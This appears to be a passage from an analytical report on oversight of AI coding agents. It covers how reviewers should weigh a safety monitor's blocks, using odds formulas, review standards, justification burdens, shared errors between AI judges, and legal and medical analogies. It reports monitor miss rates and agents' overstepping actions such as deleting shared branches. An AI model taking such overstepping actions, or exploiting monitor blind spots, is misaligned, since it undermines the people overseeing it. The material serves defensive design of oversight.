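Letting the best reviewers override freely while holding the rest to a stricter standard requires knowing who the best are, which is difficult. The judges averaged about 600 cases each, but Angelova and colleagues still considered their estimates too imprecise to show reliably how each judge performed. A programmer who sees a few blocked commands a month will never build up a comparable record. Most companies will have to set one standard of review for the whole group unless they test reviewers in some other way.

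A company also faces both of the economists' difficulties. A reviewer who lifts fewer blocks than a colleague may be more cautious without being better at spotting danger, so a fair comparison holds the share of lifted blocks constant. A blocked command never runs, so somebody has to examine it or run it on a copy of the project to find out whether the block was right.

### Two rates for each layer

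Overall accuracy is a poor guide when danger is rare. If 20 of 10,020 commands are dangerous, a monitor that allows everything is right 99.8 percent of the time. A layer's reliability depends on the share of dangerous commands it flags and the share of harmless ones it flags by mistake. Dividing the first by the second shows how many times more likely the layer is to flag a dangerous command than a harmless one, and so how strongly a flag counts as evidence of danger.

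By Anthropic's earlier figures, the monitor caught 83 percent of overstepping actions and blocked 0.4 percent of harmless ones, which gives it a weight of about 200. The testers refused 13.6 percent of dangerous commands, and Claude Code's users refuse 3 percent of all the commands they see, which gives people a weight of only about 4.5. That estimate is rough, because the testers were not users and users refuse commands for reasons other than danger. On the same figures, a person's approval lowers the odds of danger by only about a tenth.

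*EduPanel* (2026) found a similar ratio among experts reviewing an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. Some of the ratings contained planted errors. The experts objected to 44 percent of the planted errors and 10 percent of the correct ratings, so an objection was 4.4 times as likely when the rating was wrong. They often recognised a bad rating without changing their own, so an organisation should measure what its reviewers decide as well as what they notice.

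Planted cases are the practical way to test a human reviewer, because real dangerous commands are too rare. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends regularly measuring how many planted faults a reviewer catches unaided, and having reviewers record a judgment before they see the machine's. It also suggests comparing how often reviewers override the machine with the machine's measured error rate. If most of a monitor's blocks are false alarms and reviewers lift only a few, the reviewers are either deferring heavily to the monitor or not reading the blocked commands.

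Planting twenty dangerous commands can expose an unreliable reviewer, because one who wrongly clears a fifth of such commands has only about a 1 percent chance of catching all twenty. But the test's reliability depends on the planted commands, since a layer's score can vary a great deal with the material. Anthropic's monitor missed 17 percent of a small set of real overstepping actions, 11 percent of the commands in the tester study, and 7 percent of a set of synthetic attacks after the company had strengthened it.

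Each layer needs separate reliability scores for questions of fact and questions of consent, because a single score could give a monitor too much deference on one and too little on the other. The scores also need updating. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that extended use of AI erodes the abilities that oversight requires. If they are right, a reviewer who passed a test last year may no longer deserve the same confidence.

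### The deference formula

Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, shows how to combine these rates:

**odds of danger = prior odds × weight of the monitor's verdict × weight of the reviewer's own evidence**

The prior odds are the number of dangerous commands for each harmless one before anybody has checked. The two weights show how many times likelier the verdict, or the evidence, would be if the command were dangerous than if it were harmless. A weight above 1 points to danger and a weight below 1 to harmlessness. The company should block the command if

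**odds of danger > cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss**

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is odds of 1 to 10, or a probability of about 9.1 percent.

The middle term of the first formula represents deference. A reviewer who reviews the case afresh sets it to 1, which discards any evidence the monitor's record provides. The formula covers only deference to knowledge, because deference to authority doesn't depend on the odds.

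In an invented example, a company's agents issue 10,000 harmless commands and 20 dangerous ones in a month, so the prior odds of danger are 1 to 500. The monitor flags 200 of the harmless commands (2 percent) and 18 of the dangerous ones (90 percent). A flag therefore has a weight of 45 (90 divided by 2) and raises the odds of danger to about 1 to 11, which means that more than nine in ten flags are false alarms.

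If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, the company should block whenever the odds of danger are above 1 to 100. A reviewer who ignored the flag would start from odds of 1 to 500 and would need evidence of danger of at least 5 to 1 before blocking. A reviewer who counts the flag starts from 1 to 11 and should lift the block only on evidence of harmlessness of at least 9 to 1. A programmer's feeling that the old branches are probably fine would not meet that standard, but opening them and finding that everything in them is saved elsewhere might.

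The strength of evidence a reviewer needs to overrule a flag rises in proportion to how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the evidence that the command is safe must be 90 to 1. If it is as bad as ten, the flag alone does not justify a block, and the reviewer should let the command through unless they find another sign of danger. The law's named standards of proof are points on the same scale.

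The formula keeps the estimate of danger separate from the seriousness of each kind of mistake, but reviewers may not do so on their own. Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026), in *When Policies Change Probabilities*, asked four AI reviewers how likely each of a set of software changes was to fail its tests. In one version of the request, accepting a bad change was as serious as rejecting a good one. In another it was ten times as serious, and the request stated the resulting threshold. The evidence was the same, but the estimates moved by 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points on average. For three of the four reviewers, the shift was clearly larger than the variation between repeated runs of the same request.

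The shifts varied in direction, but they led to bad decisions. Under the high-cost instructions, all four reviewers did worse than if they had rejected every change. When Kudum and colleagues applied the same high-cost threshold to estimates made under equal costs, losses fell for all four, though mostly because that policy rejected nearly everything. By design, half of the changes in the test were faulty, a far higher share than in ordinary work. The reviewers were AIs, and people may respond differently, but collecting a reviewer's estimate first and applying the costs afterwards takes little effort.

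### When deferential review costs less

Reviewers won't calculate odds for every command, so a company will usually pick a standard of review and see how people perform under it. Suppose that in the same invented month, reviewers told to decide afresh dismiss 90 percent of the monitor's false alarms and 20 percent of its correct flags. If reviewers are told to dismiss a flag only for clear error, they dismiss 40 percent of the false alarms and 3 percent of the correct flags.

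| Policy for the 218 flags | Harmless commands still blocked | Dangerous commands released | Cheapest if one miss costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore every flag | 0 | 18 | Under about 1.4 false alarms |
| Fresh review | 20 | 3.6 | About 1.4 to 33 false alarms |
| Clear-error review | 120 | 0.54 | About 33 to 148 false alarms |
| Uphold every flag | 200 | 0 | Over about 148 false alarms |

Fresh review frees 100 more harmless commands than clear-error review, but it also releases 3.06 more dangerous ones on average. The two break even when one miss does as much harm as about 33 false alarms (100 divided by 3.06). If a wrongly blocked command wastes five minutes of a programmer's time, clear-error review is better whenever a miss destroys more than about two hours and 45 minutes of work. Losing a colleague's week of work on a branch is far worse than that, and far worse than 148 false alarms,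 so on these numbers the company would do best to uphold every flag on that kind of deletion.

The break-even point depends heavily on how common dangerous commands are. If the agents issued 2 a month instead of 20 and all the rates stayed the same, the break-even point would rise from 33 to about 327. As agents become safer, a larger share of flags are false alarms, so the case for deferring to those flags weakens even though the monitor is as good as before.

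If a fresh review takes longer than a clear-error review, and the extra time per flag is a tenth as bad as a false alarm, counting that time across 218 flags lowers the break-even point to about 26.

*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) gives a rule for whether to consult a fallible reviewer at all. A case should go to a reviewer only if the expected loss from leaving the machine's decision in place exceeds the cost of the review plus the expected loss from the reviewer's own mistakes. Suppose a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, reviewing is free, and the reviewer has the same error rate on harmless and dangerous commands. In the invented month, reviewing the monitor's flags would be worthwhile only if the reviewer was right more than 90 percent of the time. Reviewing its clearances would require more than 98 percent accuracy, because the reviewer could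 mistakenly block so many harmless commands.

### Shared errors

The last term of the formula is easy to get wrong. It has to measure what the reviewer's evidence adds to the monitor's verdict. If the reviewer reads the same text as the monitor and makes the same mistakes, the reviewer's verdict adds nothing, however accurate the reviewer is on average.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often different checks on an agent's actions, run before the actions are carried out, miss the same ones. Yang gave several AI judges and a set of fixed text-matching rules the same labelled actions, 560 of which should have been blocked. Two of the AI judges each missed 10.5 percent of these 560. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed the same action about 1.1 percent of the time, but they did so 5.2 percent of the time. The fixed rules missed 13.4 percent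 on their own, but combining them with one of these judges left only 1.3 percent uncaught, close to what independence would predict.

The second AI judge also missed about half of the dangerous actions that the first had missed. When the second judge also clears an action, the remaining odds of danger should therefore fall by roughly half, whereas a calculation that assumed the judges' errors were independent would divide them by about nine. Using a judge from a different company did not reliably help. When Yang counted a referral to a human as a miss, four AI judges together performed like 1.65 independent ones.

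A layer's accuracy also did not reliably indicate how much it added. Yang extended the fixed rules with a set for cloud services, which cut their misses by a fifth, but the extension caught nothing that three AI judges together would have let through. Independence is not enough either, because the fixed rules missed 53 percent of the dangerous actions in a collection from areas they did not cover. Yang also could not distinguish shared errors on cases that are hard for everyone from shared errors with another cause. The study had no human layer, so it did not measure how far a person's errors overlap with a monitor's.

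A stronger model may fail to correct a weaker one's mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, studied AI systems that grade essays, chatbot replies and other texts against written criteria. They gave three general-purpose language models the items that a cheap grading model had got wrong with the most confidence. The three models repeated the wrong answer 96.0 percent of the time, compared with 50.3 percent if the errors had been independent. More expensive models from the same companies still repeated it 94.8 percent of the time. Passing the cheap model's uncertain cases to one of the expensive models raised accuracy by at most 1.7 percentage points over the best single model. Grading essays isn't safety monitoring, but the result is a reason not to assume that a more expensive monitor should overrule a cheaper one.

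If two layers share errors, checking only the cases where they disagree will miss many mistakes. In *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026), two AI agents that sorted cases by risk were both wrong 13.4 percent of the time, compared with the 3.8 percent expected if their errors had been independent. Their combined system made 57 percent of its errors when the two agents agreed.

People and machines can also share blind spots. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites breast-cancer screening, where lesions that are difficult for radiologists are also difficult for AI. It recommends testing clinicians and the AI system on the same cases and counting the errors they share. The tester study allows a rough version of that count. Testers refused 15 percent of the dangerous commands that the monitor caught but only 5 percent of those it missed, so they were less reliable on the commands where a second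 check was most needed.

Harmless commands can also mislead both layers. A monitor's false alarms are the harmless commands that look most dangerous, so a reviewer will probably clear fewer of them than of ordinary commands. If fresh review in the invented month cleared 60 percent of the false alarms instead of 90 percent, and nothing else changed, the break-even point would fall from 33 to about 13. A company that measured its reviewers on ordinary commands would overestimate the benefit of fresh review.

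### Hierarchies and appeals

Economists studied similar trade-offs long before AI oversight. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares two ways of arranging people who sometimes misjudge projects. In a two-person hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if both people approve it. In a two-person polyarchy, one approval is enough. If each person independently approves a project with probability p, the hierarchy approves it with probability p² and the polyarchy with probability 2p − p². The hierarchy therefore lets through fewer bad projects, but also fewer good ones.

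The two arrangements give different results only when the verdicts are mixed, so the better one depends on whether projects with mixed verdicts are worth doing on average. In an oversight chain, the "project" is running the command, and letting either layer block it creates a hierarchy. In the invented month, a fresh reviewer clears 180 harmless commands and 3.6 dangerous ones that the monitor flagged, a ratio of 50 to 1. If the company had to either uphold every flag or accept every fresh clearance, it should uphold the flags once a miss does more than 50 times as much harm as a false alarm.

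Clear-error review improves on both options because it separates firm disagreement from mild disagreement, which a simple yes or no from the reviewer would not do. Suppose fresh review would clear every command that clear-error review clears. Clear-error review clears 80 harmless commands and 0.54 dangerous ones, about 148 to 1. Fresh review also clears commands on which the reviewer disagrees with the monitor less firmly. These include 100 harmless commands and 3.06 dangerous ones, about 33 to 1. If one miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, the company should side with the reviewer when the disagreement is firm and with the monitor when it is mild.

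Sah and Stiglitz also found that people in a hierarchy should set a lower bar for approval than people in a polyarchy, since somebody else will check any project they approve. This makes sense only if the other person actually checks. A programmer may approve a command with little scrutiny because the monitor has already checked it, and the team that tunes the monitor may accept more misses because a programmer will look. A company that tested each layer alone would then overestimate how reliable the two are together.

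A related paper, *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985), argues that enough fallible decision-makers in the right arrangement could decide perfectly, as long as their decisions were better than random, and that only the cost would prevent this. Shared errors would also prevent it, because adding reviewers who all make the same mistake does not correct it.

Courts limit the work of review by waiting for someone to appeal. Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, argues that appeals correct mistakes with few resources because litigants often know when a court has erred and the higher court hears only some cases. An appeals process can therefore be a better use of resources than making trials more accurate. Similarly, a programmer can often tell when the monitor has wrongly blocked a command. But in the invented month, improving the monitor would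 be safer than changing the standard of review. Halving its false alarms while still catching the same dangerous commands would free 100 harmless ones. Switching from clear-error to fresh review would free the same number but also release about three dangerous commands.

Appeals correct errors well only if those who can bring them have suitable motives. Shavell (2010) points out that an appellant may not value a reversal as society does, for example when its main benefit is new law. A programmer whose command is wrongly blocked may run it by hand instead of appealing, and the company will never learn that its policy needs correcting. An agent may appeal too often, objecting to correct blocks as readily as to wrong ones.

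Researchers dispute whether an appeal is itself evidence of a mistake. Schwartz criticised Shavell's model, in which the appeals judge considers only what happened at trial and infers nothing from the appeal itself. Shavell (1996) defended this assumption in *Reply to a Comment on The Appeals Process*. Under the formula, an oversight chain should count the appeal as evidence if the company has measured how strong that evidence is. If programmers contest half of the wrong blocks but only a tenth of the correct ones, a contest multiplies the odds that the blocked action was harmless by 5. That ratio will change with the effort required to contest a block. Programmers may contest nearly everything if it takes one click, and may leave even obvious mistakes alone if it takes an hour of explanation.

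## Set the burden of justification for agreeing and disagreeing

Suppose a company tells its programmers to judge every blocked command afresh, but requires a written explanation only from those who lift a block. A programmer who is only fairly sure that the monitor is wrong will often decide that the explanation isn't worth the trouble and leave the block in place, much as an appeals judge applying clear-error review would let a ruling stand despite similar doubts. The requirement has changed the standard of review, although the policy still describes the old one.

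### The price of an explanation

A short calculation shows how far a form can move the standard. Suppose a wrong decision costs the reviewer 1, whether the mistake is keeping a bad verdict or overturning a good one. Let p be the probability, in the reviewer's opinion, that the monitor is wrong, and let c be the cost of explaining an override, in the same units. Keeping the verdict has an expected cost of p. Overriding it has an expected cost of 1 − p, plus c for the explanation. The reviewer therefore overrides when

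**2p − 1 > c**

which is the same as saying that p must exceed (1 + c) ÷ 2. If explaining costs nothing, the reviewer overrides whenever they are more than 50 percent sure that the monitor is wrong. If c is 0.6, they have to be more than 80 percent sure. If c is 1 or more, they never override, even when certain, because the explanation costs them at least as much as the mistake.

Suppose that, among 100 wrong verdicts, the reviewer is more than 50 percent sure of the mistake in 70, including 25 where they are more than 80 percent sure. They correct 70 without the form but only 25 with it, so the burden of justification alone preserves 45 verdicts that the reviewer thought were probably wrong. The log shows only that a person looked at each block and kept it, so these errors may later be counted as correct verdicts.

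The result depends on what the reviewer personally stands to lose. A programmer whose own work is held up has a lot at stake, while a reviewer on another team may lose almost nothing by leaving a block in place. If the reviewer loses s instead of 1 from each kind of mistake, the threshold becomes (s + c) ÷ 2s. With c still at 0.6, a reviewer with 6 at stake overrides at 55 percent, and a reviewer with 0.6 at stake never does. A fixed form therefore discourages small corrections the most and has the least effect on decisions the reviewer considers serious, which is a problem for a company that introduced the form to prevent dangerous overrides.

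### Blame for a mistaken override

Filling out a form takes the same effort however the override turns out, but people are blamed only for overrides that go wrong. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) presents a mathematical model of a decision-maker who fears this kind of blame. An algorithm recommends either a safe action, such as jailing a defendant, or a risky one, such as releasing the defendant. The decision-maker then chooses, using both the recommendation and private information. The decision-maker and the algorithm's designer agree on how bad harm and needless caution are, but the decision-maker suffers an extra loss when they take the risky action against a safe recommendation and it turns out badly.

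There are two reasons to expect such a loss. Departing from a recommendation may bring an audit or a public backlash. People also tend to feel losses more keenly than equal gains, and they may measure both against the recommended action.

Let F be the cost of needless caution, M the cost of harm and Δ the extra loss. Without the extra loss, the decision-maker takes the risky action if the probability of harm is no more than F ÷ (F + M). After a safe recommendation, the extra loss lowers that limit to

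**F ÷ (F + M + Δ)**

If both mistakes carry a loss of 1 and the extra loss is 3, the limit falls from 50 percent to 20 percent. The reviewer now has to be at least 80 percent sure that the safe recommendation is wrong. A form that adds a loss of 0.6 produced the same threshold, because a one-in-five chance of losing 3 is also an average loss of 0.6. The two effects differ when the reviewer is certain, because a certain reviewer doesn't fear blame but still has to fill in the form.

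McLaughlin and Spiess prove that increasing the extra loss people face for wrongly departing from a recommendation makes them follow recommendations more but never improves their decisions, because they make less use of what they privately know. Decisions worsen most in hard cases, where nobody can be confident enough to risk the blame. In some settings, people who fear blame would decide better without a recommendation.

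The loss need not be that severe. In the paper's simplest example, the person and the machine each see one of two independent random numbers between 0 and 1, and the case is bad if the two add up to 1 or more. If both kinds of mistake carry the same loss, a person deciding alone is wrong 25 percent of the time, and one who also sees the machine's recommendation is wrong 12.5 percent of the time. Adding an extra loss of 3 for mistaken departures from safe recommendations raises the second figure to about 14.8 percent. Even an unlimited extra loss raises it only to about 18.8 percent, still well below 25 percent. In this example, an organisation that can't remove the fear of blame should still show people the recommendation.

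### Recommendations to bail judges

If blame affects decisions, a recommendation should change them even when it adds no new information. A Kentucky law that took effect in June 2011 made it possible to test this. When police arrested someone, a court officer filled in a checklist that classed the defendant as low, moderate or high risk, and then phoned a judge, who set bail within a few minutes. The new law kept the same checklist but recommended release without money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. A judge who disagreed had to give a reason, though a few words such as "flight risk" were enough.

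*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studied about 131,000 cases from before and after the change. High-risk defendants were the comparison group because the law made no recommendation for them. Release without money bail rose by 50 percent among low-risk and moderate-risk defendants.

Part of that increase may have occurred because the law also required judges to consider the risk levels, which had been optional. Albright estimated that judges had already used them in about 80 percent of cases. After allowing for the remaining cases, Albright estimated the effect of the recommendation itself at 30 to 40 percent for defendants near the line between moderate and high risk. The effect also appeared among people who faced minor charges and had no risk factors. Lenient decisions for this group rose by about 15 percentage points, even though judges learned nothing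 from the checklist that wasn't already obvious.

Albright thinks the recommendation protected judges from criticism. A judge's mistake is visible when someone they release commits a crime, but not when they jail someone needlessly. After the law, Albright explains in McKay (2025), *Who decides?*, "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature". The Kentucky law thus in effect lowered the penalty for agreeing, whereas McLaughlin and Spiess's model adds a penalty for disagreeing. Either change moves the threshold, because only the difference between the two penalties matters. In an oversight chain, a monitor's clearance could likewise protect a reviewer from blame when a command turns out to be harmful.

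Most Kentucky judges still overrode the recommendation most of the time. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* reports that the median judge released only 37 percent of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. The overall release rate for these defendants, which includes people who paid bail, rose from 63 to 67 percent. It would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the recommendation. Having to say a few words over the phone was a very light burden, and it had to counter the judges' fear of releasing the wrong person.

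The effect may have been even larger in US immigration detention. Albright cites Hausman (2024), which found that release rates halved after the immigration agency stopped recommending release. But the agency changed its risk predictions at the same time, so the study can't show how much of the fall came from the recommendations.

### Drug alerts that are hard to dismiss

Hospitals can test a burden more directly by imposing it on randomly chosen doctors. Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania did this with an alert about prescribing the blood thinner warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a combination that raises the risk of bleeding. Doctors can click past an ordinary alert, but International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* describes the trial's alert as a hard stop, because doctors had to phone the pharmacy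 to go ahead.

The trial assigned 1,981 clinicians to the hard stop or to ordinary practice. According to Penn Medicine, the university's health system, their prescriptions set off 342 alerts. The researchers counted a response as desirable if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. That happened after 57.2 percent of alerts in the hard-stop group and 13.5 percent in the ordinary-practice group. After six months, the university's review board ended the trial early because four patients in the hard-stop group had been late in receiving a drug they needed, though none came to harm.

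The researchers measured whether clinicians gave way, which is only good if the alert was right. Some clinicians who dropped an order must have had a sound reason for placing it, as those four cases show. The trial doesn't show how many others gave way wrongly without a noticeable delay in treatment. Its hard stop also required the same phone call whether or not the patient could wait, so it was most harmful for patients who needed a drug immediately.

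Alerts generally do more good than harm. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* covers 69 studies, nearly all of which reported better prescribing. Most of the studies that followed patients also reported better outcomes. The review names Strom's trial as an exception, along with a heart surgery alert that was meant to shorten antibiotic courses but was followed by an increase in surgical infections. A rule about drug combinations rests on well-established pharmacology, but an organisation can't assume its monitor's verdicts are equally sound.

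Asking for a justification may also have no visible effect. The pilot trial *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* randomly assigned primary care clinicians to combinations of three measures: accountable justifications, suggested alternatives and comparison with their peers. The prescribing rate for respiratory infections that don't call for antibiotics fell from 24.7 percent to 5.2 percent in a year, but none of the three measures had a significant effect on it. All the clinicians had completed an educational module beforehand, and once the rate was that low, a justification requirement had little room to reduce it further. The trial is therefore only weak evidence that justification requirements don't work.

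### Sentences inside and outside the guidelines

American criminal courts also have an asymmetric burden of justification. The federal Sentencing Guidelines recommend a range for each sentence, and that range has been advisory since 2005. In *Rita v. United States* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed appeals courts to presume that a sentence within the range is reasonable, and it accepted a brief explanation from the sentencing judge.

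The Supreme Court held in *Gall v. United States* (2007) that a judge who sentences outside the guidelines range must consider the size of the departure and give sufficient reasons for an unusually lenient or harsh sentence. Appeals courts may also consider the size of the departure, but they review the sentence only for abuse of discretion. They may not require "extraordinary" circumstances or use a formula that sets how strong the justification must be from the percentage of the departure. The law therefore requires more explanation for disagreeing with a recommendation than for agreeing with it, but limits how much more.

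Trial judges anticipate review, so a strict standard of review can affect sentences that nobody appeals. The law professors Bibas and Schanzenbach consider this the more important effect of the threat of reversal and welcome it because it makes sentencing more consistent. Likewise, a reviewer who expects an auditor to question every override will override less, even if the auditor never checks.

The standard for reviewing criminal sentences has changed several times, so researchers can check whether judges respond. Appeals courts applied deferential abuse-of-discretion review under a 1996 decision (*Empirical Questions and Evidence in Rita*, 2007). Congress replaced it with fresh review of departures from the sentencing guidelines in 2003, and deferential review returned in 2005. Fischman and Schanzenbach (2011) reasoned in *Do Standards of Review Matter?* that if strict review restrains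 judges, their differences should widen when review becomes more deferential. They found that Democratic appointees gave more lenient sentences than Republican appointees, and that the gap grew significantly under deferential review.

Judges who had joined the bench before the guidelines existed responded differently. They departed from the guidelines more often and gave shorter sentences, but the standard of review made no significant difference to how far they differed from their colleagues. Fischman and Schanzenbach suggest that review restrains judges more if they respect the rules behind it. If programmers behave similarly, a form might deter those who trust the monitor from disagreeing with it, but have little effect on those who think it's a nuisance. The company would then lose its most thoughtful corrections while still getting the least thoughtful ones.

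Pressure to stay within a recommended range does the most damage when the range is wrong. Albright describes research by Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) on sentencing cases with miscalculated recommendations. Sentences moved in the direction of the mistake, whether the recommendation was too high or too low.

### Screeners who overrode wrong scores anyway

A burden of justification doesn't always stop people from correcting a machine. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers see a risk score calculated from government records when they decide whether a report of possible child abuse or neglect needs an investigation. The county later discovered that a technical fault had been feeding wrong data into some of the scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault to check whether workers had noticed that something was wrong.

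The workers were less likely to follow the tool when the score on their screen was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They didn't know about the fault, but they had spoken to the caller, which gave them evidence the fault couldn't distort. They were probably more confident in those cases, and the threshold model predicts that confident reviewers will override despite the burden. The result is more impressive because many of the errors were mild.

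Despite this finding, the burden could still be harmful. Workers who override wrong scores more often than right ones may leave many wrong scores in place, as the reviewer in the invented example does. A supervisor's approval also differs from a form because the supervisor shares the responsibility. A worker who fears blame may be more willing to override with a supervisor's agreement than alone, and a company could use that effect deliberately.

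### When a burden on overriding helps

Requiring reviewers to justify overrides helps if they are less reliable than they think. The best argument for making overrides harder is that many are mistakes. Angelova and colleagues, for example, found bail judges who did worse than the algorithm they overrode. But mistakes alone don't justify the requirement. If reviewers who are 60 percent sure an override is right are right 60 percent of the time, and wrongly overriding is as bad as wrongly deferring, they should override, and having to fill in a form would only get in their way.

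Suppose a monitor gives 1,000 verdicts, of which 100 are wrong. As before, reviewers correct 70 of the wrong ones without the form and 25 with it. One group of reviewers judges its own confidence well, and overturns 25 right verdicts without the form and 5 with it. An overconfident group overturns 90 without the form and 10 with it.

| Reviewers | Errors left without the form | Errors left with the form |
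|---|---|---|
| Confidence matches accuracy | 55 | 80 |
| Overconfident | 120 | 85 |

The form affects only cases where the reviewer is between 50 and 80 percent sure that the monitor is wrong. The first group is right in 69 percent of those cases and the overconfident group in 36 percent. A company can find out which group its reviewers resemble by having them record their confidence on planted cases and checking how often they were right at each level. If they are right less than half the time when they say they are 60 or 70 percent sure, requiring them to justify overriding the monitor would reduce errors.

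A burden of justification can also make up for a reviewer who underestimates the harm of a miss. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, a reviewer should lift a block only when about 91 percent sure that the command is harmless. A reviewer who treats both mistakes as equally bad would lift it at 50 percent. Requiring this reviewer to fill out a form before lifting a block raises the threshold to 91 percent if the reviewer considers filling it out about 0.82 times as bad as making either mistake.

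The same form would be harmful if it applied to every disagreement with the monitor. Suppose the monitor clears a command and the reviewer suspects that it's dangerous. If each kind of mistake is as bad as before, the reviewer should stop the command once they think there's about a 9 percent chance that it's dangerous, but the form would make them wait until they were 91 percent sure. A company that wants to prevent dangerous mistakes should therefore ask for reasons from a reviewer who lets a flagged command run, but not from one who stops a command that the monitor cleared.

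### Automation bias and Article 14

Having to justify disagreement makes people keep verdicts they think are wrong. Automation bias, which is trusting a machine's output too much and checking it too little, can prevent them from suspecting a mistake in the first place. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (Kazim and Tomlinson, 2023) distinguishes two resulting kinds of error. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice, and in an omission error, a person overlooks a problem because the machine did not flag it. A reviewer who trusts a monitor too much would therefore uphold its false alarms and overlook the problems it misses.

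The evidence for automation bias is substantial but mixed. A 2012 review of 74 papers found it fairly consistently across fields such as aviation and health care. In three later Dutch experiments with 2,854 participants, however, people followed a numerical prediction no more readily when told it came from an algorithm than when told it came from a human expert. Civil servants in the third experiment followed the algorithm less, perhaps because a scandal over the tax authority's use of an algorithm in childcare benefits had recently been in the news. Kazim and Tomlinson suggest that the bias may be stronger among officials who use such tools routinely and have got over any early scepticism. A programmer who works with a reliable monitor every day is in a similar position.

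People rely on a machine more when they have several tasks at once or when its output is hard to check. Kazim and Tomlinson note that this can happen even if people don't trust the machine much. Work that demands too little attention can also increase reliance.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include certain systems for education, asylum and criminal proceedings. Providers must supply these systems in a way that enables overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that this is the only psychological bias the Act names. The Act doesn't mention algorithm aversion, the opposite tendency to ignore a machine after seeing it make mistakes.

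Laux and Ruschemeier's main objection is that the duty to enable awareness of automation bias applies to the provider but not to the organisation that uses the system. The bias arises in that organisation, which decides how many cases each person reviews and what happens to someone who overrides the system. The organisation must only assign competent people to the oversight role. The duty to enable awareness is also hard to enforce, because proving that a reviewer relied on the system too much usually requires knowing what the right decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards that accompany the Act to refer to current research on automation bias and to hold both the provider and the organisation using the system responsible.

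A programmer who knows all about automation bias can recognise that a block is probably wrong and still leave it in place because lifting it means an hour of paperwork. Training may improve the programmer's estimate of p, but it doesn't lower c, so the review process can still push staff who are fully aware of the bias to agree with the machine.

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, would place the burden of justification on the organisation instead. Green reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that most evidence suggests people can't reliably do the oversight the policies ask of them. As a result, the policies make flawed algorithms look safe and let agencies shift the blame to the staff who operate them. Green would require an agency to justify in writing its use of an algorithm and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight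 works, before the public reviews and approves the plan. A company could adopt this proposal without the public review by requiring whoever designs the override form to show that the form improves decisions.

### Ways to even out the burden

The simplest remedy is to ask reviewers for reasons whether they agree or disagree. If explaining agreement carries a burden d, the reviewer overrides when 2p − 1 exceeds c − d, so equal burdens restore the 50 percent threshold. Asking for reasons may also make people check more carefully. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which holding people accountable for their decisions reduced automation bias.

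At two minutes each, writing reasons for all 218 flags in the invented month would take a little over seven hours. Reviewers will also be tempted to paste "agree with monitor" into every form, which would bring back the asymmetry between agreeing and disagreeing. To prevent this, the company could ask reviewers, whether they agree or disagree, to write one sentence giving the fact that decided the case, such as who last changed the branch.

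Even when keeping and overriding a block require the same paperwork, reviewers will feel safer keeping it if managers investigate only the overrides that go wrong. The company could also investigate wrongly kept blocks, and protect reviewers whose overrides were reasonable given what they knew. Kentucky's experience suggests that this kind of protection can change decisions substantially.

Having reviewers record their own judgment before they see the monitor's helps to measure their reliability, and it can also even out the burden of justification. The monitor's verdict then can't be their default while they form a view, but they can still take it into account afterwards. If the two judgments differ, the company can require an explanation whether the reviewer keeps their judgment or switches to the monitor's. Both choices then take the same effort, and reviewers don't have to explain cases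 where they and the monitor agreed independently. Reviewers might try to avoid writing explanations by guessing what the monitor decided, so explaining has to take little effort.

Recording a judgment first works only if the reviewer can't already tell what the monitor decided. In Claude Code, the agent normally turns to the user because the monitor has blocked something, so the request itself reveals the verdict. A company that wanted independent judgments would have to also show reviewers some commands that the monitor had cleared.

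McLaughlin and Spiess propose instead that the algorithm make fewer recommendations. If people are too reluctant to depart from a safe recommendation, the algorithm should give it less often. It could also answer "don't know" in borderline cases, so that the person learns the case is close and has no recommendation to depart from. A monitor could do this by asking about doubtful commands and blocking only clearly bad ones. This loses some information, since the reviewer can't see which way the monitor was leaning. The loss is worth accepting mainly when reviewers know a lot that the monitor doesn't, as when a programmer knows what "old branches" means.

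The burden of justification can also vary with the stakes. In *Gall*, the Supreme Court let the justification grow with the size of the departure without tying it to a formula. The law professor O'Hear has proposed a sliding scale of deference in sentencing appeals, which would strengthen the appeals courts' role but leave more room for local values where they matter most. For blocked commands, the burden could depend on whether anyone can undo the action. Lifting a block on deleting temporary files might take one click, while lifting one on permanently deleting a shared branch might take a written reason and a colleague's approval. The company should also provide a faster route for emergencies, so that urgent repairs aren't delayed the way four patients were in Strom's trial.

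The company could test the form's effect by removing it for a randomly chosen half of its reviewers and giving all reviewers the same planted cases. The cases should include both correct and mistaken blocks, because a form that reduces mistaken overrides will usually reduce correct ones too.

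## Choose which verdicts reach the next layer

A standard of review affects only the verdicts that someone reviews. In the invented month, a reviewer who checks all 218 of the monitor's flags won't see the 2 dangerous commands that the monitor cleared, whatever standard the reviewer applies.

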